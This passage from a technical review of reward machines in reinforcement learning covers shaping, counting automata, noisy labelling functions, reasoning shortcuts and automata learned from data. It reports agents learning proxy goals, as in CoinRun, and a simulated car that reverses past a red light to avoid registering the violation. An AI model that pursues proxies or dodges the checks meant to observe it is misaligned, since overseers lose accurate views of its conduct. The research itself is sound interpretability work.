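The hierarchical method gives each arrow its own subpolicy in the form of an option, a standard device in reinforcement learning. An option consists of a set of situations where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Here, an arrow's option can start only in the machine state at the arrow's tail, and it stops when the machine state changes or the run ends. A higher-level policy then chooses the next option.

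Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent must bring coffee and mail to the office, collecting them in either order. The machine has four working states. Five options move it forward: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and delivery. Another four correspond to staying in each of the working states, for a total of nine. The higher-level policy receives the agent's position and the machine state, so it can learn to fetch the closer item first.

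Each option trains on the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus *r*⁺ if the machine takes its intended arrow or an adjustment *r*⁻ if the machine takes a different arrow to another state. In the grid-world experiments, *r*⁺ was 1 and *r*⁻ was 0. All the options learn from every step, because the algorithm can compute the reward each would have received. By definition, every arrow that leads to failure, such as breaking a plant, also has an option. The experimenters removed these options and the ones for staying put.

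The method can learn a longer route than necessary because an option's reward does not depend on what happens after the option stops. For example, one coffee machine might be 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another 5 steps from the agent but only 4 from the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the option's bonus is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the near machine and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the far one, so the coffee option learns to go to the near one, and the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9. The higher-level policy cannot correct this because it has only one coffee option to choose.

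This narrowness is useful to a reader, however, because an option trained to take one arrow as quickly as possible has a simpler job than a subpolicy that also prepares for later stages. The option is also a more natural part to reuse if somebody changes the machine. Counterfactual experience produces the better route by mixing the stages together, so a clean division into subgoals sometimes leads to a worse solution.

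### Shaped rewards, computed by hand

The delivery task pays nothing until the end, which makes it slow to learn. Reward shaping adds small rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of addition leaves the best policies unchanged. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

*r′* = *r* + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a tiny environment in which a single action can trigger any arrow, and find the value *v* of each state under the best choices. All terminal states have potential 0, so the delivery machine has three states for this purpose: "needs coffee", "has coffee" and "ended". With γ = 0.9:

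*v*(ended) = 0

*v*(has coffee) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

*v*(needs coffee) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The potential is the negative of the value, so Φ is −0.9 for "needs coffee", −1 for "has coffee" and 0 for "ended". The shaped rewards follow:

| Transition | Original reward | Addition | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still needs coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Collects coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
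| Breaks a plant before coffee | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Still has coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| Breaks a plant with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Delivers | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 2 |

The agent receives a reward of 0.1 per step with coffee and 0.09 without, a difference that Toro Icarte and colleagues describe as an incentive to collect coffee. The rest of the table looks alarming because breaking a plant gives an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1, while collecting coffee gives none.

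Shaping adds 0.9 to the discounted total of every run from the start, because each step's potential cancels against the next, so the best policy stays the same. An agent that breaks a plant on its first step gets 0.9 and the run ends. An agent that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is also 0.9. Both would get 0 without shaping. The four-move delivery gets 0, then 0.1, 0.1 and 2, which after discounting comes to 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629, compared with 0.9³ = 0.729 without shaping.

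*Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) uses a different sign convention, which produces very different-looking numbers. Its potentials are positive, each equal to γ raised to the power of the state's distance from the goal. If distance means the number of arrows left, "needs coffee" has potential 0.81 and "has coffee" has 0.9. Staying without coffee then gives a reward of −0.081 per step, while collecting coffee still gives 0. The shaped reward for a single step is easy to read but reveals little about what the training favours, so a person inspecting a shaped agent's reward rule should look at the original rewards or at totals over whole runs.

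### What the experiments measured

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested how much experience the agents needed and how good their final policies were. In the office, agents learned four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four marked places, always without breaking plants. The score was the average reward per step, scaled so that the best possible policy gets 1 and a policy that takes 104 steps when the best takes 100 gets 0.96. Over 60 runs, agents trained with counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal behaviour and needed far less experience than agents using plain Q-learning on the pairs. Agents using the hierarchical method learned faster at first but settled on worse routes.

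The pattern was similar in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards are rarer and plain Q-learning made little progress. It also held in "water world", where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order and a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Reward shaping helped plain Q-learning and counterfactual experience in the grids, but made every method worse when agents learned all ten water-world tasks together.

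The methods differed most clearly on a task where a simulated two-legged cheetah had to run back and forth between two points. In each 1,000-step episode, agents trained with counterfactual experience completed about 9 laps on average, and those trained with the hierarchical method completed about 6. The first group learned to slow down before each turning point, while the hierarchical agents reached it at full speed and overshot. The standard algorithm, which had the machine state but used neither method, was no better than random after 30 million steps. The hierarchical method did best on a second task, a straight run through five checkpoints, where preparing for the next stage did not help.

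The methods that need less experience take more computing time because they make many more updates per step. Training on all the water-world tasks took about 3 hours with the standard algorithm, 23 with counterfactual experience and 37 with the hierarchical method.

None of these experiments tested transparency. Nobody had to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward machine, and the scores do not show what the agents had learned to recognise. In the office, the agent observes only its position, so it could not have learned to recognise a coffee machine. It learned routes to particular squares, which is enough for a perfect score as long as the objects stay in place. The experiments also used a perfect labelling function throughout, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call unrealistic for many real problems. They add that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of designers forgetting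 to penalise unwanted side effects.

### What a finite machine can express

*LTL and Beyond* (2019) describes how software can build reward machines from formulas in several formal languages, including LTL, so that the same training methods work for all of them. The resulting machine gives a reward whenever the events so far satisfy the formula. For the delivery task, the formula needs an extra clause that allows the agent, once it has coffee, to be at the office only at the final step. Without this clause, an agent that stayed in the office would collect the reward repeatedly.

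A reward machine built from a formula may be much harder to read than the formula itself. Alechina and Logan note that, in the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Combining several rewarded formulas multiplies the sizes of their automata, so four automata with five states each can produce a machine with up to 625 states. *LTL and Beyond* reports that translation tools work well in practice, but that concerns whether software can build the machine, and most readers would still have no use for a diagram with hundreds of states.

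Reward machines cannot express every task. A machine with finitely many states can recognise exactly the patterns called regular languages, which include sequences, loops, choices and prohibitions, but not unlimited counting. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) explains that, for a counting task, a designer can build a reward machine for any particular number *N*, but no single machine works for every *N*.

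*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. In one example, the agent has to visit a square marked A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. Each A adds 1 to the counter, B moves the machine to its second working state, and each C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches 0, the task ends with a reward of 1. Two working states are enough for any number of visits. The machine's arrows can depend on whether the counter is zero but not on its exact value, which the policy does receive.

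In a harder office task, the agent collects a random number of letters, makes exactly one coffee for each, and delivers everything. The counting version of the reward machine has three working states and two counters. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counts, so its number of states grows with the maximum number of letters. Bester and colleagues had to write complex algorithms to generate these machines and describe them as hard to check for correctness.

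The counters make the diagram smaller but don't necessarily simplify the agent's problem. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* that the policy has to cover every combination of counter values, which can slow training severely. Their own design adds a stack, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. It suits tasks such as retracing a path out of a maze, where the policy needs only the top item. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so there is no general method for deciding whether such a machine will ever reach a given stage, but software can find every reachable stage of an ordinary reward machine by following the arrows.

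Krug and Neider address a different problem, the need to write a labelling function for each environment. Their reward machines, which they describe as interpretable, put conditions directly on the environment state. In their office environment, the state consists of the agent's two coordinates, so the condition for a subgoal is written in terms of coordinates. This removes the need to build a coffee detector, but a reader needs a map to find out that the subgoal is coffee.

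### What an observer can read from the trained agent

During a run, an observer can follow some parts of the agent exactly, but can see others only as numbers inside the network or not at all.

| Part of the agent | What an observer can read | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Machine state | The current stage, given the labels | How the network uses this input |
| Live transitions | Every event that would now change the stage, and the stage it leads to | Which event the agent is heading for, unless it uses options |
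| Reward rule | The reward for each transition | How the network weighs that reward against delay and risk |
| Labelling function | Which propositions it reports as true | Whether they are true, and how a learned detector decides |
| Policy | The chosen action and, in Q-learning, the estimated value of each action | Which features of the surroundings led to the choice |

When the agent that has to deliver both coffee and mail starts, an observer can see that the machine is in its first state, that either coffee or mail would move it forward, and that stepping on a plant would end the run. If the agent learned by counterfactual experience, nothing outside the network indicates which item it is going for. If it uses the hierarchical method, the current option has a label, such as "coffee first". The label identifies the event that triggered the option's bonus during training, but not whether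 the option follows the smell of coffee, looks for a brown rectangle or heads to a particular corner.

How opaque the policy is depends on how the algorithm stores it. In an office with 330 pairs of position and machine state and four possible moves, the policy is a table of 1,320 numbers, and a patient observer could trace every route. The water-world network has three layers of 1,024 units and more than two million connections. An observer can still read the value it assigns to each action, but the same value could result from a ball's colour, speed or position. For continuous actions, as in the cheetah, one network (the critic) estimates values and a second (the actor) chooses the action, so the agent's behaviour can differ from what the value estimates favour. This happened in CoinRun, where the critic assigned high value to the end wall and the actor ran through it.

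## How an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct automaton

A task automaton connects to the environment through a labelling function, which turns events into propositions, and subpolicies, which turn the current stage into actions. An agent can go wrong in either one even when every transition in the automaton is correct. CoinRun contains an example of a faulty subpolicy.

### CoinRun as a reward machine

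The task in CoinRun needs only one proposition, "coin", and one working stage.

| Current stage | What happens | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin yet | Agent reaches the coin | Finished (end) | 10 |
| No coin yet | Anything else | No change | 0 |

This machine gives the same reward as the original game at every step of every run, including in levels where the coin has been moved. But it would not have helped the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. The network would receive the machine state as an extra input, but its value would stay the same until the run was over. Counterfactual experience would add nothing, because the machine has no other working stage for which to replay a step. The observations and rewards used in training would otherwise be the same as before, so there is no reason to expect a different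 agent.

Now suppose that the arrow's label is "end" instead of "coin", where "end" means being at the spot by the far wall where the coin always stood in training. Each proposition has its own labelling function, and the two agree on all the training data:

*L*_coin(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *L*_end(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for every training step

The training algorithm uses these labels to compute everything it gets from the machine, including rewards, machine states, shaped rewards and replayed records. The two machines therefore train the same agent, although a person would read them as two different goals. The word "coin" never enters the network. Whether the agent learns to reach the coin or to go right depends on which is easier for that network to learn, and the diagram does not show which that is.

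### What more stages could change

Most task automata have several stages, which might help the agent learn the intended subgoals. The following arguments are based on how the training methods work and have not yet been tested in experiments.

Separate subpolicies could keep a habit from spreading between stages. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. A subpolicy trained only to open a chest would earn a bonus for opening it but nothing for picking up spare keys on the way, so it would have little incentive to collect them. But the higher-level policy would still have learned to choose between keys and chests in mazes where keys were scarce, and it might keep choosing keys.

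Replayed experience gives each stage more varied starting points. Without it, the "has coffee" stage always starts at a coffee machine. If the office is always two squares below the machine, the agent can learn to move down twice and ignore the office. With replay, the agent also trains for this stage on steps from every other square it visits, and moving down twice from most of those squares doesn't reach the office. Replay therefore discourages shortcuts that depend on where a stage starts, but it doesn't discourage heading for the north-west corner, because that shortcut depends on where the target is.

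The machine state could also make a shortcut easier to learn. In a longer version of CoinRun, the agent might have to fetch the coin and carry it back to the start. An agent without a machine needs a cue to turn around, and the coin's disappearance is an obvious one, so it has a reason to learn what the coin looks like. An agent that receives the machine state can run right until the state changes and then run left, without learning to recognise the coin, because the labelling function already detects it.

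The propositions also have a practical benefit, since they give the designer a list of things to move around during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training needs some levels that separate the proxy from the true goal. With an automaton, software could randomise the position of every object named on an arrow, so nobody would have to guess the proxy. However, each arrow can have its own proxy, so a task with five subgoals may need five kinds of variation. A designer who trains with a scalar reward could do the same, but would have to draw up the list first.

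### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test an automaton-guided agent directly for goal misgeneralization. To do so, researchers would train one agent with an automaton and another with a scalar reward in an environment where a subgoal and a proxy always coincide. They would then separate the subgoal from the proxy and compare how the agents behave. This test would take little compute in the office world.

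In the closest study, *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) asked whether an agent that learns from reward alone comes to track the stage of its task. In the simplest task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It gets a reward of 1 if the sequence ends with an even number of 1s. The agent sees every symbol but is never given the state of the task's automaton, which is "even" or "odd". Allchin then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read that state from the network's internal activity. The same kind of network tracks the state perfectly when trained on the right answers, so any shortfall comes from the learning, not the network's capacity.

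With the weaker of two standard algorithms, the agent did no better than random play on this task, and the probe did hardly better than guessing. Training for five times as long made no difference. With the stronger algorithm, the agent earned about 80% of the best possible reward, compared with 67% for random play, and the probe could partly recover the state. In a task with a three-state counter, though, longer training raised the weaker algorithm's score from 51% to 95% and made the state much easier to read. Larger counters were harder. With 11 states, the stronger algorithm recovered only 31% as much of the state as when it also trained on the true state.

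Allchin found a warning sign that anyone can check before training, which is that the task automaton is a permutation automaton. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so an agent that loses track of its state can never recover. Of 103 such automata, 86 failed the probe. The delivery machine is not a permutation automaton, because "coffee" leads to "has coffee" from both working stages. Automata outside this class can fail too.

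These results support giving agents the machine state, since reward alone often fails to teach it. They are less informative about wrong goals, because most agents that had not learned the state also earned little reward. Those agents were incompetent rather than competent at pursuing some other goal, and few agents earned high reward without learning the state. The agents also received symbols that were already identified, so these tasks gave them no opportunity to confuse one object with another, such as a coin with a wall.

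### Fool's gold

Even perfect subpolicies fail if the labelling function gives the wrong stage. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot has to dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. Its reward machine goes from "no gold" to "has gold" when the robot digs up gold, then gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the depot.

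Four squares on the right contain gold. Two squares closer to the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless, and the robot can't reliably distinguish the two metals. It has only an estimated probability that each square contains gold, which is 0.6 for one of the pyrite squares. If the detector treats anything above 0.5 as gold, digging there moves the robot's copy of the machine to "has gold". The robot then acts correctly for that stage and carries the pyrite to the depot. In the version in Li, Chen and colleagues' *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), reaching the depot ends the run, so the robot can't go back for real gold.

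The two possible errors have different costs. If the detector misses real gold, the robot digs a little longer. If it reports gold that isn't there, the machine moves on, and no arrow leads back to "no gold". One false detection at any point is therefore enough to spoil the run. If the detector has a false-positive rate of *p* per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in *n* steps is

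1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5% false-transition rate per step, the chance of at least one false transition in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Longer runs require far more accurate detectors, because even a 1% rate gives a 99% chance of at least one false transition over 500 steps.

The 64% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but real errors often aren't. A square of pyrite that looks like gold will look like gold on every visit. If errors depend only on the place, the risk grows with the number of different places the robot checks, not the number of steps. If a single misleading feature caused every error in a run, the chance of at least one error over 20 steps would stay at 5%.

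The problem is worse for rare events, because most detections of a rare event can be false even when the detector is good. Parac and colleagues give an example from the office world, which has 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. Their coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If it checked each square once, it would on average make 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 correct detections and 106 × 0.01 = 1.06 false ones. When it detects coffee, the probability that coffee is there is therefore only 1.98 / 3.04, or about 65%.

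### Acting on an uncertain stage

Li and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to track the stage when it can't trust its detector.

The naive method takes the detector's best guess at each step and feeds it to the machine as if it were certain. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every stage instead. If *b*(*u*) is the current probability of stage *u*, the new one is

*b′*(*u′*) = Σ *b*(*u*) · *P*(σ), summed over all *u* and σ with δᵤ(*u*, σ) = *u′*

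where *P*(σ) is the probability the detector gives to the set of propositions σ. This looks more careful, but it treats each reading as new evidence. Suppose the robot keeps digging in a square with an estimate of 0.3. After one dig, the probability of "has gold" is 0.3. After two it is 0.51, and after *k* digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability remains 0.3, since either every dig in that square yields gold or none does.

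The third method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a network to predict the stage from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of one square count only once. Li and colleagues prove that it is the only one of the three that can always give the right probabilities when part of the environment is hidden. Independent updating can go wrong even with an ideal detector, because the machine has no transition from "has gold" back to an earlier stage. If the robot learns before reaching the depot that the metal was pyrite, the probability for "has gold" still can't fall.

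Li and colleagues trained agents with each method in the mine and in three harder environments, and the methods led to quite different behaviour. In one of the harder environments, a car has to collect a package from beyond a traffic light and bring it home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. In another, a robot has to make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house, and each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already.

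| Method | Mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs up nearby pyrite and goes to the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs repeatedly in the same squares | Waits for green | Wanders around outside the kitchen |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Digs in several different squares | Waits for green | Does the chores |

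The reversing car avoids the observation that would register a violation. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method's best guess is always that the car did not run a red light. The agent was trained on true rewards, which penalized running the light, but only when the car got home, and the stage the agent received as input showed no violation. Similarly, while the kitchen robot waits outside, its probability that a given chore has been done after t steps rises as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, reaching 98% after ten steps, although nothing has changed in the kitchen.

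In both cases the automaton and the training reward were correct. The robot that repeatedly digs in the same square behaves as if its goal were to raise its estimate of having gold. In CoinRun the agent learned a proxy that was present in the levels, but here the proxy comes from the system that is supposed to track the task.

With temporal dependency modelling, agents learned about as fast and ended about as well as agents with a perfect labelling function in all four environments. Agents that had a memory but no reward machine made little progress. An automaton can still help, then, when its detectors are unreliable. But the method has drawbacks. In each of the three harder environments, Li and colleagues trained the stage predictor on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true stage, and a predictor trained for one machine doesn't transfer to another. The current stage is also now another network's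 estimate, so an observer can't read it exactly, which weakens one of the main arguments for task automata.

The other two methods need only a detector for individual propositions, and that detector can come from elsewhere. In the traffic-light world, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to detect propositions in images. It was nearly as effective as a network trained for the purpose.

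### Learning the machine through noisy sensors

Li and colleagues give the agent a correct machine. *Prob-IRM* learns the machine as well as the policy, using runs recorded by unreliable sensors. Parać, Nodari and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and extended it in 2026.

The sensors give a probability for each proposition at each step. From each recorded run, the program draws ten versions in which each proposition is either true or false. Whether the run succeeded, failed or was unfinished is certain. A logic-based learner then looks for a short machine that agrees with most of these examples, giving more weight to frequent versions. The policy trains with this machine and receives a probability for each stage, computed by independent updating. When the machine becomes too poor at predicting how runs end, the program learns a new one.

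In the 2026 version, Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM in the office and in water world, with sensors whose detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Agents using Prob-IRM matched agents with a handcrafted machine on the coffee and coffee-and-mail tasks at every level, but did less well at 80% when they had to visit four places in order. Agents whose machines came from a method that assumes every sensor reading is correct did well in the office with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones.

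Reaching 80% confidence for a rare event requires a very accurate sensor. With two coffee machines in 108 squares, by the same calculation as before, the sensor has to be right about 99.5% of the time. Even then, it would have about a 90% chance of at least one false detection in 500 steps, the longest run allowed on the coffee task. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but they did less well with four and mostly failed with five, because runs without sensor errors became too rare to learn from.

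When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and plant sensors all noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct handcrafted one. With the correct machine, the probability assigned to having finished the task grew a little at every step, until the run ended too early. This probability grew more slowly with the learned machine. The correct machine was therefore not the best one to train with, and a designer who chooses the better-performing machine gives up some of the clarity about the task that made the automaton readable.

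Another test replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for plants. The detector for plants, which the agent must avoid, therefore scored lowest. Agents ended below the best possible score with either machine.

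### Detectors that learn from reward

These methods use sensors that somebody has already built. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) instead gives the agent a known automaton but no labelling function, so the agent has to work out what the propositions refer to.

The method replaces the labelling function with a neural network that estimates the probability of each symbol from an observation. The software passes these probabilities through the automaton, much as in independent updating, to get a probability for each stage and then for each reward. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If the network mistakes a door for a pickaxe, some predicted rewards will usually be wrong, and training corrects the mistake.

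Sometimes no such correction is possible. In one of Umili and colleagues' examples, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door, in any order. The grid also contains a gem, which plays no part in the task. A network that labels the pickaxe "door" and the door "pickaxe" still predicts every reward correctly, because the two are interchangeable in the automaton. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three objects, and four ways to name the gem and the empty squares, since each can have either of the two names that leave the stage unchanged. All 24 resulting assignments fit all possible data perfectly, but only one is intended.

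A wrong assignment that still gives the right outputs is called a reasoning shortcut. Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it remains even with complete data, as these do. Their algorithm finds all such shortcuts for a given task, so a designer can learn before training which names the task leaves ambiguous.

The delivery machine has less symmetry. Coffee has to come before the office, so a network that swapped them would predict the wrong rewards. But breaking a plant ends the run with a reward of 0, which gives the same rewards as a run that stopped on an empty square. A network could therefore label plants as empty squares and never be corrected. If the agent lost a point for breaking a plant, the rewards would distinguish plants from empty squares, and the network could learn to recognize them.

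Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also learn the automaton from reward, fixing only the number of stages and symbols in advance. In grid worlds shown as either coordinates or images, their agents generally earned more reward in training than agents that used an ordinary recurrent network for memory. The advantage was largest on tasks with something to avoid, which they attribute to the immediate negative rewards for violations. Giving the automaton 30 stages instead of 5 made little difference. But they gave the method the correct number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many real problems.

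Dewidar and Umili describe their approach as far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, because automata are finite and compact. But their results measure reward rather than explainability, and the symbols their method learns have no names. A reader would see that symbol 3 moves the automaton from stage 2 to stage 4, but would still have to find out what triggers symbol 3.

### What a symbol's name guarantees

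Reasoning shortcuts also occur outside reinforcement learning, in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car learns to detect both through training on when to stop. Its "red light" detector may learn to respond to pedestrians as well, since either one means stopping. The car then stops when it should, but explains that it stopped for a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian.

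The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose that in an emergency the car may ignore red lights if no pedestrians are in the road. A car that labels pedestrians as "red light" will then fail to stop for them, even though both the old and new rules are correct. Formal verification wouldn't catch the error, because it would only prove that the car stops whenever it applies the symbol "pedestrian", which no longer covers all pedestrians.

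How much a name guarantees depends on where its detector came from.

| Source of the "coffee" detector | What the name guarantees |
|---|---|
| A programmer reads it from the simulator | The fact itself, as the programmer defined it |
| Training on labelled examples | A resemblance to the examples labelled "coffee" |
| Training on rewards with a known automaton | An event that moved the automaton in the right way during training |
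| Training on rewards with a learned automaton | Nothing, until a person examines the symbol and names it |

Most experiments with reward machines run in a simulator, where the name the automaton uses for an event is reliable by construction. Their results therefore don't show how readable an automaton would be on a robot with a camera.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the training objective. Checking the rules alone can be hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Automata that people can read may still be small enough to check by brute force, as with the 24 assignments above.

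Labelled examples are the most direct remedy, and a few may be enough to improve concept learning substantially. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a design that compares each input with stored examples of each concept. With one labelled example per concept, the design raised the F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. It works best when examples of the same concept form clear clusters inside the network.

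Labels help only if the examples separate the concept from things that usually appear with it. A picture of a coin from an original CoinRun level also shows the end wall, so a detector trained on such pictures could learn to detect either one. Rewards from these levels leave the same ambiguity. Even with labels, someone still has to supply pictures of coins in other places and of walls without coins.

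A detector and a policy trained on the same levels can also learn the same mistake. Suppose a coin detector trained on the original CoinRun levels learns to respond to the end wall, and the agent learns to run there. When somebody moves the coin, the agent runs past it to the wall, the detector outputs "coin", and the machine moves to "finished". The log then shows a success instead of the stalled stage that would have alerted an observer.

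## Reading goals from automata learned from data

A task automaton that a person wrote before training can't show what an agent has learned. One that software derives from data may reveal more, but what it describes depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the software receives | What the automaton describes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own runs | The events in each run and how the run ended | The task that the environment rewards |
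| Expert demonstrations | The experts' routes and a map of the propositions | Rules that explain the routes, which the agent then follows |
| A finished agent | The agent's choice of action after each history | The agent's behaviour |

### Automata learned from the agent's own runs

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) introduces ISA, a method that learns an automaton while the agent trains. A labelling function turns each run into a list of events. ISA also takes as input whether the run reached the goal, hit a dead end such as a broken plant, or is still unfinished. The automaton must end in its success state for all goal runs, in its failure state for all dead-end runs, and in neither for all unfinished runs.

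ISA searches for such an automaton by inductive logic programming, which looks for a short set of logical rules consistent with all the examples. It begins with three states (start, success and failure) and no arrows between them. Whenever the automaton misclassifies a run, ISA adds the run to its examples and searches again. It adds a state only if no automaton of the current size fits, so the result is always the smallest automaton that fits the runs so far, given a limit on the number of arrows between any two states.

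Suppose the agent's first success in the delivery task is the four-move run past the coffee machine to the office. A single arrow from start to success labeled "office" fits that run, but it fails once the agent enters the office without coffee and the run continues. An arrow labeled "coffee" also fails once the agent picks up coffee and the run continues. No three-state automaton fits all of these runs, so ISA adds a fourth state, which corresponds to "has coffee".

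The automaton thus depends on which mistakes the agent happens to make. If the only way into the office led across the coffee machine's square, no run would contradict the "office" arrow. The final automaton would leave out coffee and still match every run in that building, but it would be incorrect for other buildings.

The exact conditions on the arrows can mislead a reader too. In the smallest automaton for the delivery task, the arrow from start to failure has the condition "plant and not coffee", which wrongly suggests that breaking a plant is acceptable on a square with a coffee machine. The "not coffee" only stops two arrows from firing at once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that negated conditions usually arise for this reason and are not the important part of a subgoal. Agents that learned their automata eventually earned about as much reward as agents with handcrafted ones,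 so these misleading conditions did little harm to performance.

The smallest automaton is not always the most useful one for the agent. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, illustrate this with a building where the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or the green room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. At least three reward machines give exactly these rewards:

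- One state, which gives 1 for eating a cookie.
- Three states, which stand for pressing the button, trying the blue room, and trying the green room.
- Four states, which stand for no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the blue room, and a cookie in the green room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues select the machine whose state best predicts what the agent could observe next. For a machine state *u* and a current observation σ, let *N*(*u*, σ) be the set of observations that came next in the recorded runs. The software looks for the machine that minimises the sum of

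log |*N*(*u*, σ)|

over all recorded steps. Consider an agent in the hallway that is about to enter a room. With the one-state machine, it could next observe the orange room, or the blue or green room with or without a cookie, which makes five possibilities and a cost of log 5 ≈ 1.61. If the four-state machine is in "cookie in the blue room", only three possibilities remain, and the cost is log 3 ≈ 1.10.

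This criterion produces a good memory, but the machine's states need not be subgoals. For example, the state "cookie in the green room" describes what the agent can know about the building. The criterion does not use the rewards, which the software fills in afterwards from averages. On large sets of runs, the best results came from a local search with random restarts. This search can return a different machine each time, so two people could read different machines for the same environment.

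In both methods, someone supplies the detectors, and a separately learned policy controls movement between stages. Either method would therefore learn the same automaton from an agent that heads for coffee as from one that heads for the north-west corner.

### Rules inferred from demonstrations

An automaton is more informative about an agent that has no other source of goals. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) built such an agent in *Learning and planning with logical automata*. It infers an automaton from expert demonstrations, then calculates its actions from the automaton with a planning algorithm instead of a trained policy network.

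Araki and colleagues used programs as the experts. They wrote each task's rules in LTL, translated them into an automaton, and placed obstacles and other objects at random on a grid. A shortest-path algorithm then found the quickest route that obeyed the rules. The learner received the routes and a map showing which proposition holds on each square, but not the rules. It had to infer the number of stages, the transitions between them and the reward for each stage.

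The software infers the automaton by Bayesian inference, starting from prior assumptions about automata and adjusting them to make the experts' moves more probable. To judge a possible automaton, it works out how an agent following that automaton would act and compares this with what the experts did. The experts' routes contain information that a list of events would miss. The experts never touch an obstacle, so "obstacle" never appears among the events, but they take detours that would be pointless if touching obstacles carried no penalty.

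The prior assumptions favour automata with one goal state and one trap state, in which obstacles lead to the trap and empty squares change nothing. They also favour a positive reward for the goal and a negative one for the trap. So when the learned automaton sends the agent to the trap state for touching an obstacle, a reader can't tell how much of that rule came from the demonstrations and how much from the assumptions.

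The planning algorithm, logical value iteration, repeats three calculations until the values settle. Here *s* is a square, *u* is a stage, *a* is a move, and *p*(*s*) is the proposition that holds on the square:

*Q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) = *R*(*u*) + γ · Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s′*, *u*)

*W*(*s*, *u*) = max *Q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) over all moves *a*

*V*(*s*, *u*) = Σ *TM*(*u′* | *u*, *p*(*s*)) · *W*(*s*, *u′*)

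The first two lines are ordinary planning, in which a move is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the square it leads to. The third line uses the transition matrix *TM* to carry value from one stage to another. In the delivery task, it would make the coffee machine's square as valuable at "needs coffee" as it is at "has coffee". The squares around it would then gain value, so an agent without coffee would walk towards the machine.

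The reward depends only on the stage, so only the transitions in the matrix and the distances on the map can make one square more attractive than another. Such an agent can't have a hidden preference for the north-west corner. If it goes there for no good reason, the matrix must contain a transition that makes going there worthwhile, or the map is wrong.

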